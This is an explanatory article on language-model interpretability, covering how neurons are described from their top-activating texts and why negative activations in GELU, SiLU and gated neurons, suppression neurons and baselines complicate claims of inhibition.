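# Negative activations and inhibition in language-model neurons, and why explanations from top-activating examples miss them

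## How neurons are explained from the texts that activate them most

A neuron explanation is a short, plain-language description of what a neuron responds to, such as mentions of a deadline or words related to snow. To write one for a language model, researchers usually run the model over a large sample of text, pick out the passages on which the neuron's output is highest, and describe what those passages have in common.

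### What a neuron is

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Within each layer an attention block moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) then processes every token separately. Neither of them overwrites the token's vector. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as a running sum:

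rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is the token's vector after layer i, and aᵢ and mᵢ are what the attention block and the MLP layer add to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, and after the last layer the model converts it into a score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next.

Each MLP layer has thousands of neurons that operate in parallel. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024, has 458,752 neurons.

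In its simplest form, a neuron has two vectors, its reading weights and its output weights. It multiplies the reading weights, entry by entry, with the residual stream and sums the products to get the pre-activation, which measures how far the stream points in the direction of the reading weights. A nonlinear function turns the pre-activation into the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its output weights by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, call the reading weights "readers" and the output weights a "writer". The output weights are the same for every text, so what the neuron adds to the stream changes from token to token only because its activation does.

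ReLU, the simplest nonlinear function in common use, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a small example with three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 gets a pre-activation of 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Another with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets about −3.02, which ReLU turns into zero, so this neuron adds nothing. Most current models replace ReLU with smooth functions called GELU and SiLU, often in gated neurons, which compute two numbers from the residual stream and multiply them. All of these neurons can have negative activations.

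### Explaining, simulating and scoring

Feucht and Bau trace the idea of understanding a unit through the input that excites it most to 2009, when Dumitru Erhan proposed searching for the image that maximises a unit's output. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, early units responded most to lines and curves in particular places, and late units to whole digits. With text, researchers more often search existing passages for those that activate a neuron most. For a long time a person had to read these passages, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons.

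In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL from the texts that activate it most, and then to check those explanations. Most later work derives from their procedure.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that, to explain neurons, the OpenAI team first ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded how strongly every neuron activated on every token. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. These top-activating examples make up one in 12,000 of the excerpts.

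GPT-4, the explainer, then writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. Its prompt lists the tokens of the five excerpts, with the neuron's activation beside each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and includes a few solved examples from other neurons.

A plausible description may still be wrong, so the next step tests it. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, gets the description and some new text, but no activations, and predicts the activation on each token, again from 0 to 10. The prediction is the average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that the simulator assigns to each, so it can fall between whole numbers (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). If the simulator puts half its probability on 6 and half on 8, the prediction is 7.

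The last step compares the predictions with the neuron's real activations. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two:

score = Σ(pₜ − p̄)(aₜ − ā) / √[Σ(pₜ − p̄)² · Σ(aₜ − ā)²]

In this formula aₜ is the real activation on token t, pₜ is the predicted one, ā and p̄ are their averages, and the sums run over all tokens in the test texts. The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real values, and 0 when there is no linear relation between them. The score doesn't depend on units, so predictions on a scale from 0 to 10 can be compared with raw activations. Its square is the share of the variation in the real activations that a linear fit to the predictions accounts for.

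An explanation's score depends on which texts are used to test it. Most neurons activate strongly only occasionally, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out in *Automated Interpretability*, so a handful of random excerpts may contain hardly any strong activation to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore used a "top-and-random" test as well as a purely random one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the top-and-random test as five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. The random excerpts penalise descriptions that are too broad, since a simulator given a vague description will predict activation where there is none. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, say that including the top-activating excerpts reduces variance with little computation but also introduces bias, because it gives the rarest and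 strongest activations far more weight than they have in ordinary text.

Correlation is also a substitute for a more direct test. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI could replace a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measure how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They compared this with the change from replacing the activations with their average. The test shows whether a description captures what matters for the model's output, but it takes a lot of computation. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the OpenAI team found correlation a reasonable proxy and mostly used it instead.

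### Results, and the method today

The first results were poor. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024), which reuses the data, reports an average score of about 0.15. A correlation of 0.15 corresponds to only about 2 per cent of the variation. Scores also fell with depth in the network. In announcing the work, OpenAI reported just over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, which it said meant that they accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". It added that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

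Explanations with high scores can still be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues treated each explanation as a strict claim that the neuron activates on all texts about some concept and on no others. They found high error rates even among the best-scoring 0.6 per cent of neurons. When they intervened on the neurons, they found little or no sign that the neurons carried the concept to the model's output.

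Later work kept the outline of the procedure and improved its parts. Lee and colleagues showed the explainer the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. This format raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.21 when the explainer was GPT-3.5, the weaker model, but made no significant difference with GPT-4. The prompt format therefore can't have been the reason the original scores were low.

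Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, gained more by sampling 25 descriptions of each MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeping the one with the highest simulation score, which cost about five cents per neuron. They trained a small model to act as the simulator. Sampling many descriptions helps because their scores can vary widely. Among five candidates for one neuron in the last layer, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. On a subset of neurons that people had also described, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.15 from 2023, because the model and simulator were different and the test used a higher proportion of top-activating excerpts (20, with 5 random ones).

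*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a single sentence doesn't describe them well. NeuronScope splits a first, broad explanation into separate concepts and revises the description of each based on its score. The average number of concepts per neuron was between two and six, depending on the model and layer. Average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across three models. The explanations are still based on the texts with the highest activations.

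Many researchers now apply the same steps to sparse autoencoders, separately trained models that rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few features, each of which needs a description as a neuron does. Paulo and colleagues replaced simulation with tests that need less computation, for example asking a language model whether a whole passage activates the feature. Simulation is still used, however. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses it as one of four measures, with Google's Gemini Flash making the predictions, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) includes a version that runs OpenAI's original prompt on an open-weight Llama model.

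### What the explanations are for

OpenAI presented its project as a step towards finding problems, such as deception or biased rules of thumb, that a model's answers might not reveal. A searchable set of neuron descriptions helps with this because someone who wants to know why a model gave a strange answer can look up which neurons were active, read what they respond to, and switch off or strengthen the ones that seem responsible. Choi and colleagues built an interface for this.

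Arora and colleagues used the same descriptions to trace how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. For that question, they identified the 257 neurons that contributed most to the answer and picked out 23 with informative descriptions. These fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state instead. They also multiplied the activation of a single neuron, described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, by factors between 0 and 2. This could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 such questions they tested.

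Arora and colleagues chose neurons for their calculated effect on the answer and only then read the descriptions. That order matters given what Huang and colleagues had found. A description by itself only identifies which texts go together with high activation. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its explanations described a correlation, left out the neuron's downstream effects, and might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

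### Texts outside the list

Bills and colleagues gave the explainer only top-activating examples because this produced the best scores, and adding texts with lower activations made the scores worse. But the examples at the very top may be unusually alike in meaning. Pichat and colleagues took the 100 tokens with the highest average activation for each neuron in the first two layers of GPT-2 XL, and compared tokens next to each other in the ranking. These neighbours tended to be more alike in meaning the higher they ranked. The trend was weak, but it ran in this direction for about three quarters of the neurons in one layer and four fifths in the other.

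Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from top examples alone were concise and accurate about those examples but missed much of the remaining activation range. Using examples from every level of activation could produce descriptions too broad to mean anything. Avrahamy and colleagues split a neuron's weights into many separate directions without running the model on any text. A language model then describes each direction from the 50 vocabulary tokens that match it best and the texts that activate it most, and these descriptions are merged into one for the neuron. To compare the result with other methods, they had a language model judge which of two descriptions better explained a given text. Their largest margins over the descriptions by Choi and colleagues came on texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, where they won 63 to 69 per cent of the comparisons. Those texts are still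 close to the top of a sample of two million tokens.

Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour they wanted to understand depended on neurons whose activations were below the range that the descriptions covered. In the original set-up, the explanation is based on only five of 60,000 excerpts. These five don't show what the neuron adds to the residual stream on the other 59,995, where its activation may be moderate, close to zero or negative.

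## How a neuron's activation becomes negative

A ReLU neuron can't have a negative activation, but neurons in current models can, in two ways. GELU and SiLU return slightly negative values, never below about −0.28, when the pre-activation is negative. Gated neurons also multiply the result by a second number, which can be negative, and the product has no lower limit. In both cases, the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output weights from the residual stream instead of adding one.

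### The dip below zero

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU from a random rule. Suppose a neuron either keeps its pre-activation x or replaces it with zero, and keeps it with probability Φ(x), the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution is x or less. GELU is the average result:

GELU(x) = xΦ(x)

A pre-activation of 2 has a 98 per cent chance of being kept and is otherwise set to zero, so its average output is 1.95. A pre-activation of −1 has a 16 per cent chance of being kept, so its average output is −0.16. ReLU would always keep the 2 and set the −1 to zero.

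SiLU, which some papers call Swish, has the same form with a different factor, the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ):

SiLU(x) = xσ(x)

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the SiLU for networks that learn to play Tetris and Atari games. Both formulas multiply the pre-activation by a factor between 0 and 1, so the activation always has the same sign.

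Each curve is lowest where its slope is zero. Lee (2023), in *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning*, puts GELU's minimum at x ≈ −0.75, where the activation is about −0.170. The slope of SiLU is σ(x)(1 + x(1 − σ(x))), which is zero when xσ(x) = x + 1. Since xσ(x) is SiLU itself, its minimum value is x + 1, which is about −0.278 at x ≈ −1.278. The two dips have nearly the same shape because GELU is close to xσ(1.702x), an approximation given by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which is the SiLU curve shrunk by a factor of 1.702 in both directions.

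| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | about −6 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.015 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1.28 | 0 | −0.128 | −0.278 |
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.170 | −0.241 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.580 | 0.509 |
| 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.152 | 1.002 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

At pre-activations below the minimum, both curves rise back towards zero. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) explains that SiLU does this because, when x is very negative, σ(x) shrinks roughly like eˣ, faster than x grows in magnitude, so their product approaches zero. The corresponding factor in GELU shrinks even faster, and its output is already close to zero at a pre-activation of −3. A SiLU neuron needs a pre-activation of −6 or lower to get about as close.

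### The same gap on both sides of zero

The dip is only half of the difference between SiLU and ReLU. The full relation is:

SiLU(x) = ReLU(x) − |x|σ(−|x|)

SiLU lies below ReLU by the same amount at x and at −x, because xσ(x) = ReLU(x) − |x|σ(−|x|) and the subtracted term depends only on the size of x. For negative x, the equation holds because ReLU(x) is zero and x equals −|x|. For positive x, it holds because the identity σ(x) = 1 − σ(−x) turns xσ(x) into x − xσ(−x). At −1.28, SiLU is −0.278 and ReLU is 0, and at 1.28, SiLU is 1.002 and ReLU is 1.28. GELU has the same property, because Φ(x) = 1 − Φ(−x).

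GELU is close to ReLU except for inputs near zero. Researchers who run transformers on encrypted data use this to simplify GELU, because smooth functions take a lot of computation on such data. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) describes a system called SIGMA that computes GELU as ReLU minus a small correction, which it applies only between −4 and 4. *PUMA* (2023), another such system, treats GELU as zero below −4 and as equal to its input above 3.

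The symmetry also matters for experiments that clamp the small negative activations to zero while the model runs. Clamping removes the dip below zero, but an equally large shortfall relative to ReLU remains in the positive activations, so it doesn't turn a GELU or SiLU neuron into a ReLU neuron.

### Lowest pre-activation and lowest activation

Someone who wants to know what a neuron does on its negative side might sort texts in ascending order, but the result depends heavily on whether they sort by pre-activation or activation. If a SiLU neuron without a gate has a pre-activation of −10 on one token and −1 on another, its activations are about −0.0005 and −0.269. Sorting by pre-activation puts the −10 token first, although the neuron writes almost 600 times less to the residual stream on that token. The texts with the lowest pre-activations are those where the stream points most strongly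 against the neuron's reading weights. They may help explain what the neuron reads, even though it writes almost nothing on them.

Sorting by activation instead finds the tokens on which the neuron subtracts most. Their pre-activations are mildly negative, close to −1.28 for SiLU and −0.75 for GELU. The order within such a list means little, because every pre-activation between −1.6 and −1 gives a SiLU activation within 0.01 of the minimum. In a large sample, many tokens will nearly tie for the lowest activation, and differences in the third decimal place will determine which of them make the list. The top of the ranking has no such crowding, because positive activations have no upper limit.

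Two different pre-activations can produce the same negative activation. SiLU, for example, gives −0.142 at both −3 and about −0.34. A token with a pre-activation of −3 is clearly opposed to the neuron's reading weights and one at −0.34 is nearly neutral, yet the neuron writes the same output for both.

### Gated neurons and the four sign combinations

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced the gated neurons that most current language models use. Such a neuron has two sets of reading weights. One gives the gate value g and the other the input value u, and the activation is:

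activation = SiLU(g) × u

A layer of these neurons is called SwiGLU, or GEGLU if GELU replaces SiLU. Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen models use SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma models use GEGLU. The gate is called open when g is positive and closed when g is negative, although a closed gate still lets a little signal through.

The input value doesn't pass through any nonlinear function and is free to take either sign, so there are four sign combinations. With gate values of 2 and −1 and input values of 3 and −3, they work out as follows:

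| Gate value | Input value | SiLU(gate value) | Activation in SwiGLU | Activation in GEGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.762 | 5.28 | 5.86 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.762 | −5.28 | −5.86 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.269 | −0.81 | −0.48 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.269 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

A neuron's activation is negative when its gate and input values have opposite signs. An open gate multiplies the input value by a number that grows with g, while a closed gate multiplies it by at most 0.278 in size. With a closed gate, the neuron would need an input value of about 19 to reach −5.28, so large negative activations normally come from an open gate and a negative input value. They have no lower bound, since doubling the input value doubles the activation. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) conclude in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that one neuron can therefore add its output weights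 to the residual stream in some contexts and subtract them in others.

Shazeer also tested ReGLU, which puts ReLU on the gate and so allows negative activations without SiLU's dip. A closed ReGLU gate gives exactly zero, but a gate value of 2 with an input value of −3 gives −6. In his tests, a transformer with plain ReLU neurons reached a log-perplexity of 1.677 on held-out text (lower is better), compared with 1.679 for plain GELU and 1.683 for plain SiLU. The gated versions reached 1.645 with ReLU, 1.636 with SiLU and 1.633 with GELU, so the improvement came with the multiplication and not with the smooth functions. Shazeer had no explanation for the gains, which he credited to "divine benevolence", and his tests don't show whether the multiplication helps because it allows large negative activations.

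A gated neuron's activation can also be positive in two ways, because the gate and input values can both be positive or both be negative, and these may be quite different situations. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights closely match the direction for the token "again". When they ran the model on 20 million tokens, 67.7 per cent of the neuron's activations were negative because the gate was open and the input value was negative. This is unexpected, because the neuron's two sets of reading weights are similar and both point against the "again" direction, so the gate and input values should mostly have the same sign. In the strongest of these negative activations, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Both values were negative 17 per cent of the time. The strongest of those activations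 came where "again" was the next word or a plausible one, for example after "once", and the neuron raised the score of "again". They found no clear pattern in the other two combinations, including the one where both values are positive, which had the largest positive activations.

The choice of which value to sort by matters for gated neurons too. Sorting by lowest gate value finds tokens where the gate is closed. Sorting by lowest input value mixes tokens with very different activations. For example, an input value of −9 with a gate value of −8 gives an activation of only 0.02, while an input value of −3 with a gate value of 2 gives −5.28. Sorting by lowest activation finds the tokens where the neuron subtracts most, and their activations don't cluster near a minimum as they do in a plain neuron.

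### Why "positive" is a label in a gated neuron

Suppose someone reverses the sign of a gated neuron's input weights w_in, which produce u, and also the sign of its output weights w_out. The gate weights stay as they are. Writing x for the vector that the neuron reads from the residual stream, its contribution becomes:

SiLU(g) × (−w_in · x) × (−w_out)
= SiLU(g) × (w_in · x) × w_out

The second line equals the neuron's original contribution. The activation changes sign on every token and the output weights change sign too, so the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream as before. If the input branch has a bias (a constant added to u), its sign must also change. Both versions of the model then give the same outputs for every input.

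Reversing the sign is a special case of rescaling a neuron's weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that multiplying the input weights by a constant c and dividing the output weights by c doesn't change the model's output. Sign reversal is the case c = −1. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states the rule for a whole layer, where each neuron can have its own nonzero factor. With c = 10, the activation of 5.28 becomes 52.8 and the output weights shrink to a tenth of their length. Raw activations of different gated neurons therefore can't be compared without also looking at their output weights.

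The gate weights can't be reversed in this way without changing what the layer computes. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that even multiplying them by a positive constant changes the computation, because SiLU isn't proportional to its input. Reversing them would turn a gate value of 2 into −2, and its SiLU from 1.762 into −0.238. Whether a gate is open is therefore a fact about the neuron's behaviour, while the sign of the input value, and with it the sign of the activation, is a convention. The neuron still has two different sides, and the convention only determines which one is called positive.

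The top-activating examples of the "again" neuron come from the combination in which both values are positive, where Gerstner and Schütze saw no obvious pattern. Reversing the signs of its input and output weights would not change what the model computes, but the 67.7 per cent of its activations that are negative would become positive. The top-activating examples would then be the texts that continue with words like "instead" and "later", and an explainer would probably write a much clearer description. The cases where the model predicts "again" would become negative. Nothing in the architecture favours one sign over the other, which raises the question of how often the more informative side is negative across a whole model.

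The same ambiguity affects interventions. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) describes it for individual entries of the residual stream in models such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Entry 17 in one copy of a network can equal minus entry 203 in another copy that computes the same function, so raising entry 17 in the first copy has the same effect as lowering entry 203 in the second. Likewise, increasing a gated neuron's positive activations in one version of a model corresponds to making its negative activations more negative in the reversed version.

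### Why a plain GELU neuron has no such symmetry

The reversal works in a gated neuron because the activation is proportional to the input value. Changing the input value's sign changes the activation's sign, which cancels the sign change in the output weights. The reversal would also work with tanh, an older nonlinear function for which tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Sweeney notes that Sussmann proved in 1992 that networks with one layer of tanh neurons have this sign symmetry. GELU lacks the symmetry, so reversing a GELU neuron produces a different neuron. A neuron with a pre-activation of 3 adds 2.996 times its output weights. After a reversal its pre-activation is −3 and its activation −0.004, so it adds 0.004 times the original output weights. The reversed neuron has large outputs on the texts where the original's outputs were close to zero.

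*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) proves that no other choice of factors helps. Suppose that, for some constants λ and c, GELU(λx) = c × GELU(x) for every x. Dividing both sides by λx shows that Φ(λx)/Φ(x) must be the same for all x. If λ were negative, Φ(λx) would fall as x rises while Φ(x) increased, so the ratio couldn't stay constant. If λ is positive, both terms approach 1 for large x, so the ratio must be 1 everywhere, which happens only when λ = 1. Reordering the neurons is the only such change that a layer of plain GELU neurons allows. ReLU also allows rescaling by positive numbers, but no change of sign.

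GPT-2 XL uses plain GELU neurons, so every activation with a magnitude above 0.17 is positive. The top-activating examples are therefore always the texts on which the neuron's output is strongest.

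## Why a negative activation is not the same as inhibition

A plain GELU neuron never subtracts more than 0.17 times its output weights from the residual stream. Some of these neurons still lower the scores of particular tokens by a lot, because their output weights point against those tokens and a large positive activation adds a large multiple of those weights. Whether a neuron inhibits something therefore depends on its activation, its output weights and the baseline for comparison.

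### Direct effects

A neuron's direct effect on a target is the product of two numbers:

direct effect = activation × (output weights · target direction)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing, as in computing a pre-activation. The dot product is positive if the output weights point towards the target direction and negative if they point against it. For a token's score, the target direction is the vector that the model multiplies with the final residual stream to compute that score. For a later neuron, it is that neuron's reading weights. The formula leaves out anything that layers in between do with the neuron's output, and it holds the rescaling of the stream before each layer fixed.

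If the dot product is −0.5, an activation of 3 lowers the target by 1.5 and an activation of −3 raises it by 1.5. There are four cases, and researchers have found a neuron for each:

| | Output weights point towards the target | Output weights point against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Positive activation | Raises it: OLMo-7B neuron 28.4737 and "review" | Lowers it: a GPT-2 Medium neuron and tokens with an open parenthesis |
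| Negative activation | Lowers it: the OLMo-7B "again" neuron, before words like "instead" | Raises it: OLMo-7B neuron 30.10972 and "when" |

(The number before the point is the layer, counted from zero, and the number after it is the neuron's position in that layer.)

Reversing the signs of a gated neuron's input and output weights moves the neuron diagonally across this table without changing the model's behaviour. The neuron's row is therefore a matter of convention, but it still raises or lowers the target as it did before. ReLU neurons are always in the top row, and GELU neurons have only weak activations in the bottom row.

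### Suppression with positive activations

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compares the output weights of every neuron in five GPT-2 Medium models, trained from different random starting points, with the vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary. Some neurons, called prediction neurons, strongly raise the scores of a small, coherent set of tokens and barely affect the rest. Suppression neurons instead strongly lower the scores of such a set, for example numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end. The pattern is largely the same in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

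The suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines several neurons that promote or suppress the same tokens to get a better-calibrated estimate. The top-activating examples of a neuron that suppresses years may therefore well be passages in which a year comes next, and an explanation based only on these passages could easily describe the neuron as predicting years.

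Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, later found neurons of this kind in the smaller GPT-2 Small too, where ten of the 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer suppress wrong candidates.

Meta's older OPT models are an even clearer case because their neurons use ReLU, so their activations are never negative. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for neurons that detect specific tokens. They counted a neuron as a detector if it activated at least 95 per cent of the time when one of a handful of tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its activations. The largest model they examined, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 detectors. More than 80 per cent of the detectors lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them. One responds to "school" in various spellings. Its output weights give 0.10 for "girl" and −0.15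 for "School", so an activation of 2 raises the score for "girl" by 0.20 and lowers the score for "School" by 0.30. Voita and colleagues interpret this as a way of removing the current word while the model prepares to predict the next one.

### A neuron that promotes "when" through negative activations

OLMo-7B neuron 30.10972 is in the second-to-last layer, and its output weights point against "when". Gerstner and Schütze found that its gate opens if "when" is absent from the residual stream, and that its input value is negative if words related to time are present. If both conditions hold, the activation is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output weights. Subtracting them makes "when" more likely.

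Suppose the gate value is 2, the input value is −3, and the dot product of the output weights with the direction for "when" is −0.1. The activation is −5.28, and the neuron raises the score of "when" by about 0.53. If time-related words are also absent and the input value is 3, the activation is 5.28 and the score falls by the same amount.

Many of the largest negative activations fall on "at" in places where "at once" would be expected. In one passage, the text oddly continues with "as soon as". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that a machine produced this wording by paraphrasing "at once", and that the model had also seen a version with "at when". This neuron's positive activations are the inhibitory ones, so its top-activating examples would come from texts where it makes "when" less likely. Gerstner and Schütze chose their examples from neurons in the last few layers that have an unusually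 clear effect on particular tokens, so this case shows that such neurons exist but not how common they are.

### Inhibition relative to a baseline

The direct effect as defined above compares a neuron with one that writes nothing. Other comparisons are possible, and the general formula is:

effect relative to a baseline = (activation − baseline activation) × (output weights · target direction)

A neuron has an inhibitory effect on the target if this number is negative. Take a neuron with a dot product of 0.5 whose activation is usually about 2 but falls to 0 on a certain token:

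| Baseline | Baseline activation | Effect on the target | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | The neuron is silent |
| The neuron's mean | 2 | −1 | It inhibits the target |
| A contrasting text where it is more active | 3 | −1.5 | It inhibits the target |
| A contrasting text where it is negative | −1 | +0.5 | It promotes the target |

The neuron's activation is the same in every row. The opposite case also occurs in gated neurons. If a neuron with the same output weights usually has an activation of −2 and rises to 0, it stops lowering the target and, relative to its mean, promotes the target.

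The zero baseline is suited to measuring what a neuron adds to the stream. The mean is better for finding what is unusual about the neuron's contribution on a given text, since a neuron that writes much the same vector everywhere acts like a constant. A contrasting text helps answer narrower questions, such as why the model answered "Paris" to one prompt and "Rome" to another that differs by a word. The first two baselines roughly agree for neurons that are nearly always close to zero, because their mean is also close to zero, and differ most for neurons that are active on most tokens. In GPT-2 and Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all the neurons with very frequent positive activations have output weights that point nearly opposite to their reading weights. For these neurons, the choice of baseline can determine whether an ordinary activation counts as inhibition.

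A mean also depends on the texts that go into it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues) uses a mean over a sample of web text. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) uses a mean over its own test prompts, which contained false statements such as "Paris is the capital of Italy" followed by "Paris is the capital of". The model could copy "Italy" or answer "France" from what it had learned in training.

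Both groups studied entropy neurons, which show that a neuron can inhibit something with almost no direct effect. The output weights of these last-layer neurons lie almost entirely in directions that barely change any token's score. But their output makes the residual stream vector longer, so the model divides the whole stream by a larger number before computing the scores. This moves all the scores closer together and makes the model less confident. Stolfo and colleagues separated the direct effect from the effect through the divisor by replacing a neuron's activation with its mean, once normally and once with the divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons, but it removed most of the effect for some entropy neurons.

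Tighidet and colleagues replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 with their means, and the model copied from the prompt more often. It switched to the prompt's false answer on 2.5 per cent of prompts where it had given neither that answer nor the one learned in training, compared with 0.3 per cent when they replaced random neurons. Where it had given the learned answer, it switched on 0.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 0.2 per cent for random neurons. So these neurons inhibit copying relative to their mean activations, but the effect is small.

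### Four changes that can look like inhibition

Suppose the residual stream contains 4 units of the direction for "school". A neuron detects them and writes −3 units of the same direction, which leaves 1. This is removal, as in the OPT detectors. It requires the concept to be present, because the neuron wouldn't activate otherwise.

If the stream starts with no "school" and a neuron responding to something else writes −3, the result is −3. The neuron has written the opposite of the concept, which makes "school" less likely than if the stream contained nothing about it. A neuron that suppresses years when it detects a different kind of context would work this way.

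The stream can also end up with 1 unit because a neuron that normally contributes 3 of the 4 units contributes nothing on this token. The score of "school" is the same as after the removal, so you can't tell from the resulting stream alone whether a neuron was strongly active, as in the removal, or at zero, as here.

Finally, a neuron may act on the "school" direction indirectly, by writing against the reading weights of a later neuron that would have added to that direction. Gurnee and colleagues found a related mechanism that acts on attention. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens so far, and attending to the first token usually adds very little to the stream. In GPT-2 Medium, the median head's output from that token was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. A head that attends only to the first token is therefore practically switched off.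 A positive activation of one neuron in layer 4 pushes a head in layer 5 towards this state. When the researchers deleted the neuron's contribution from that head's input only, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

Effects on later neurons may be more common than effects on token scores. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) examined every neuron in the largest GELU model trained for the study, which had 405 million parameters. In 83.2 per cent of neurons, the output weights pointed against the direction the neuron reads, compared with half before training. Most neurons acted mainly through neurons in later layers, and the few that visibly changed token scores were mostly in the last layers. Comparing output weights with the vocabulary, as in the search for suppression neurons, would miss most of these effects.

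### Enrichment and depletion

Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 gated models, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, by the cosine between their input and output weight vectors. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. They counted two vectors as clearly related if their cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5. For the gate weights, only the size of the cosine matters, because the sign of the output weights is a convention.

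| | Gate weights related to output weights | Gate weights unrelated to output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights similar to output weights | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Input weights opposite to output weights | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Input weights unrelated to output weights | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

When its gate is open, a conditional enrichment neuron adds more of whatever it reads along its input weights, and a conditional depletion neuron removes some of it. Their gates respond to something else, such as whether a verb is likely to come next. The "when" neuron is a proportional change neuron. Its gate and output weights lie along the same line, and its input value determines how much it writes and with which sign.

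In all 12 models, the median cosine between input and output weights is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 up to half do. More than 80 per cent of these are conditional enrichment neurons. Depletion neurons are fewer and mostly in the last few layers. Gerstner and Schütze propose that the earlier layers add related information to concepts and the last ones remove what isn't needed to predict the next token, but testing this requires more than the weights.

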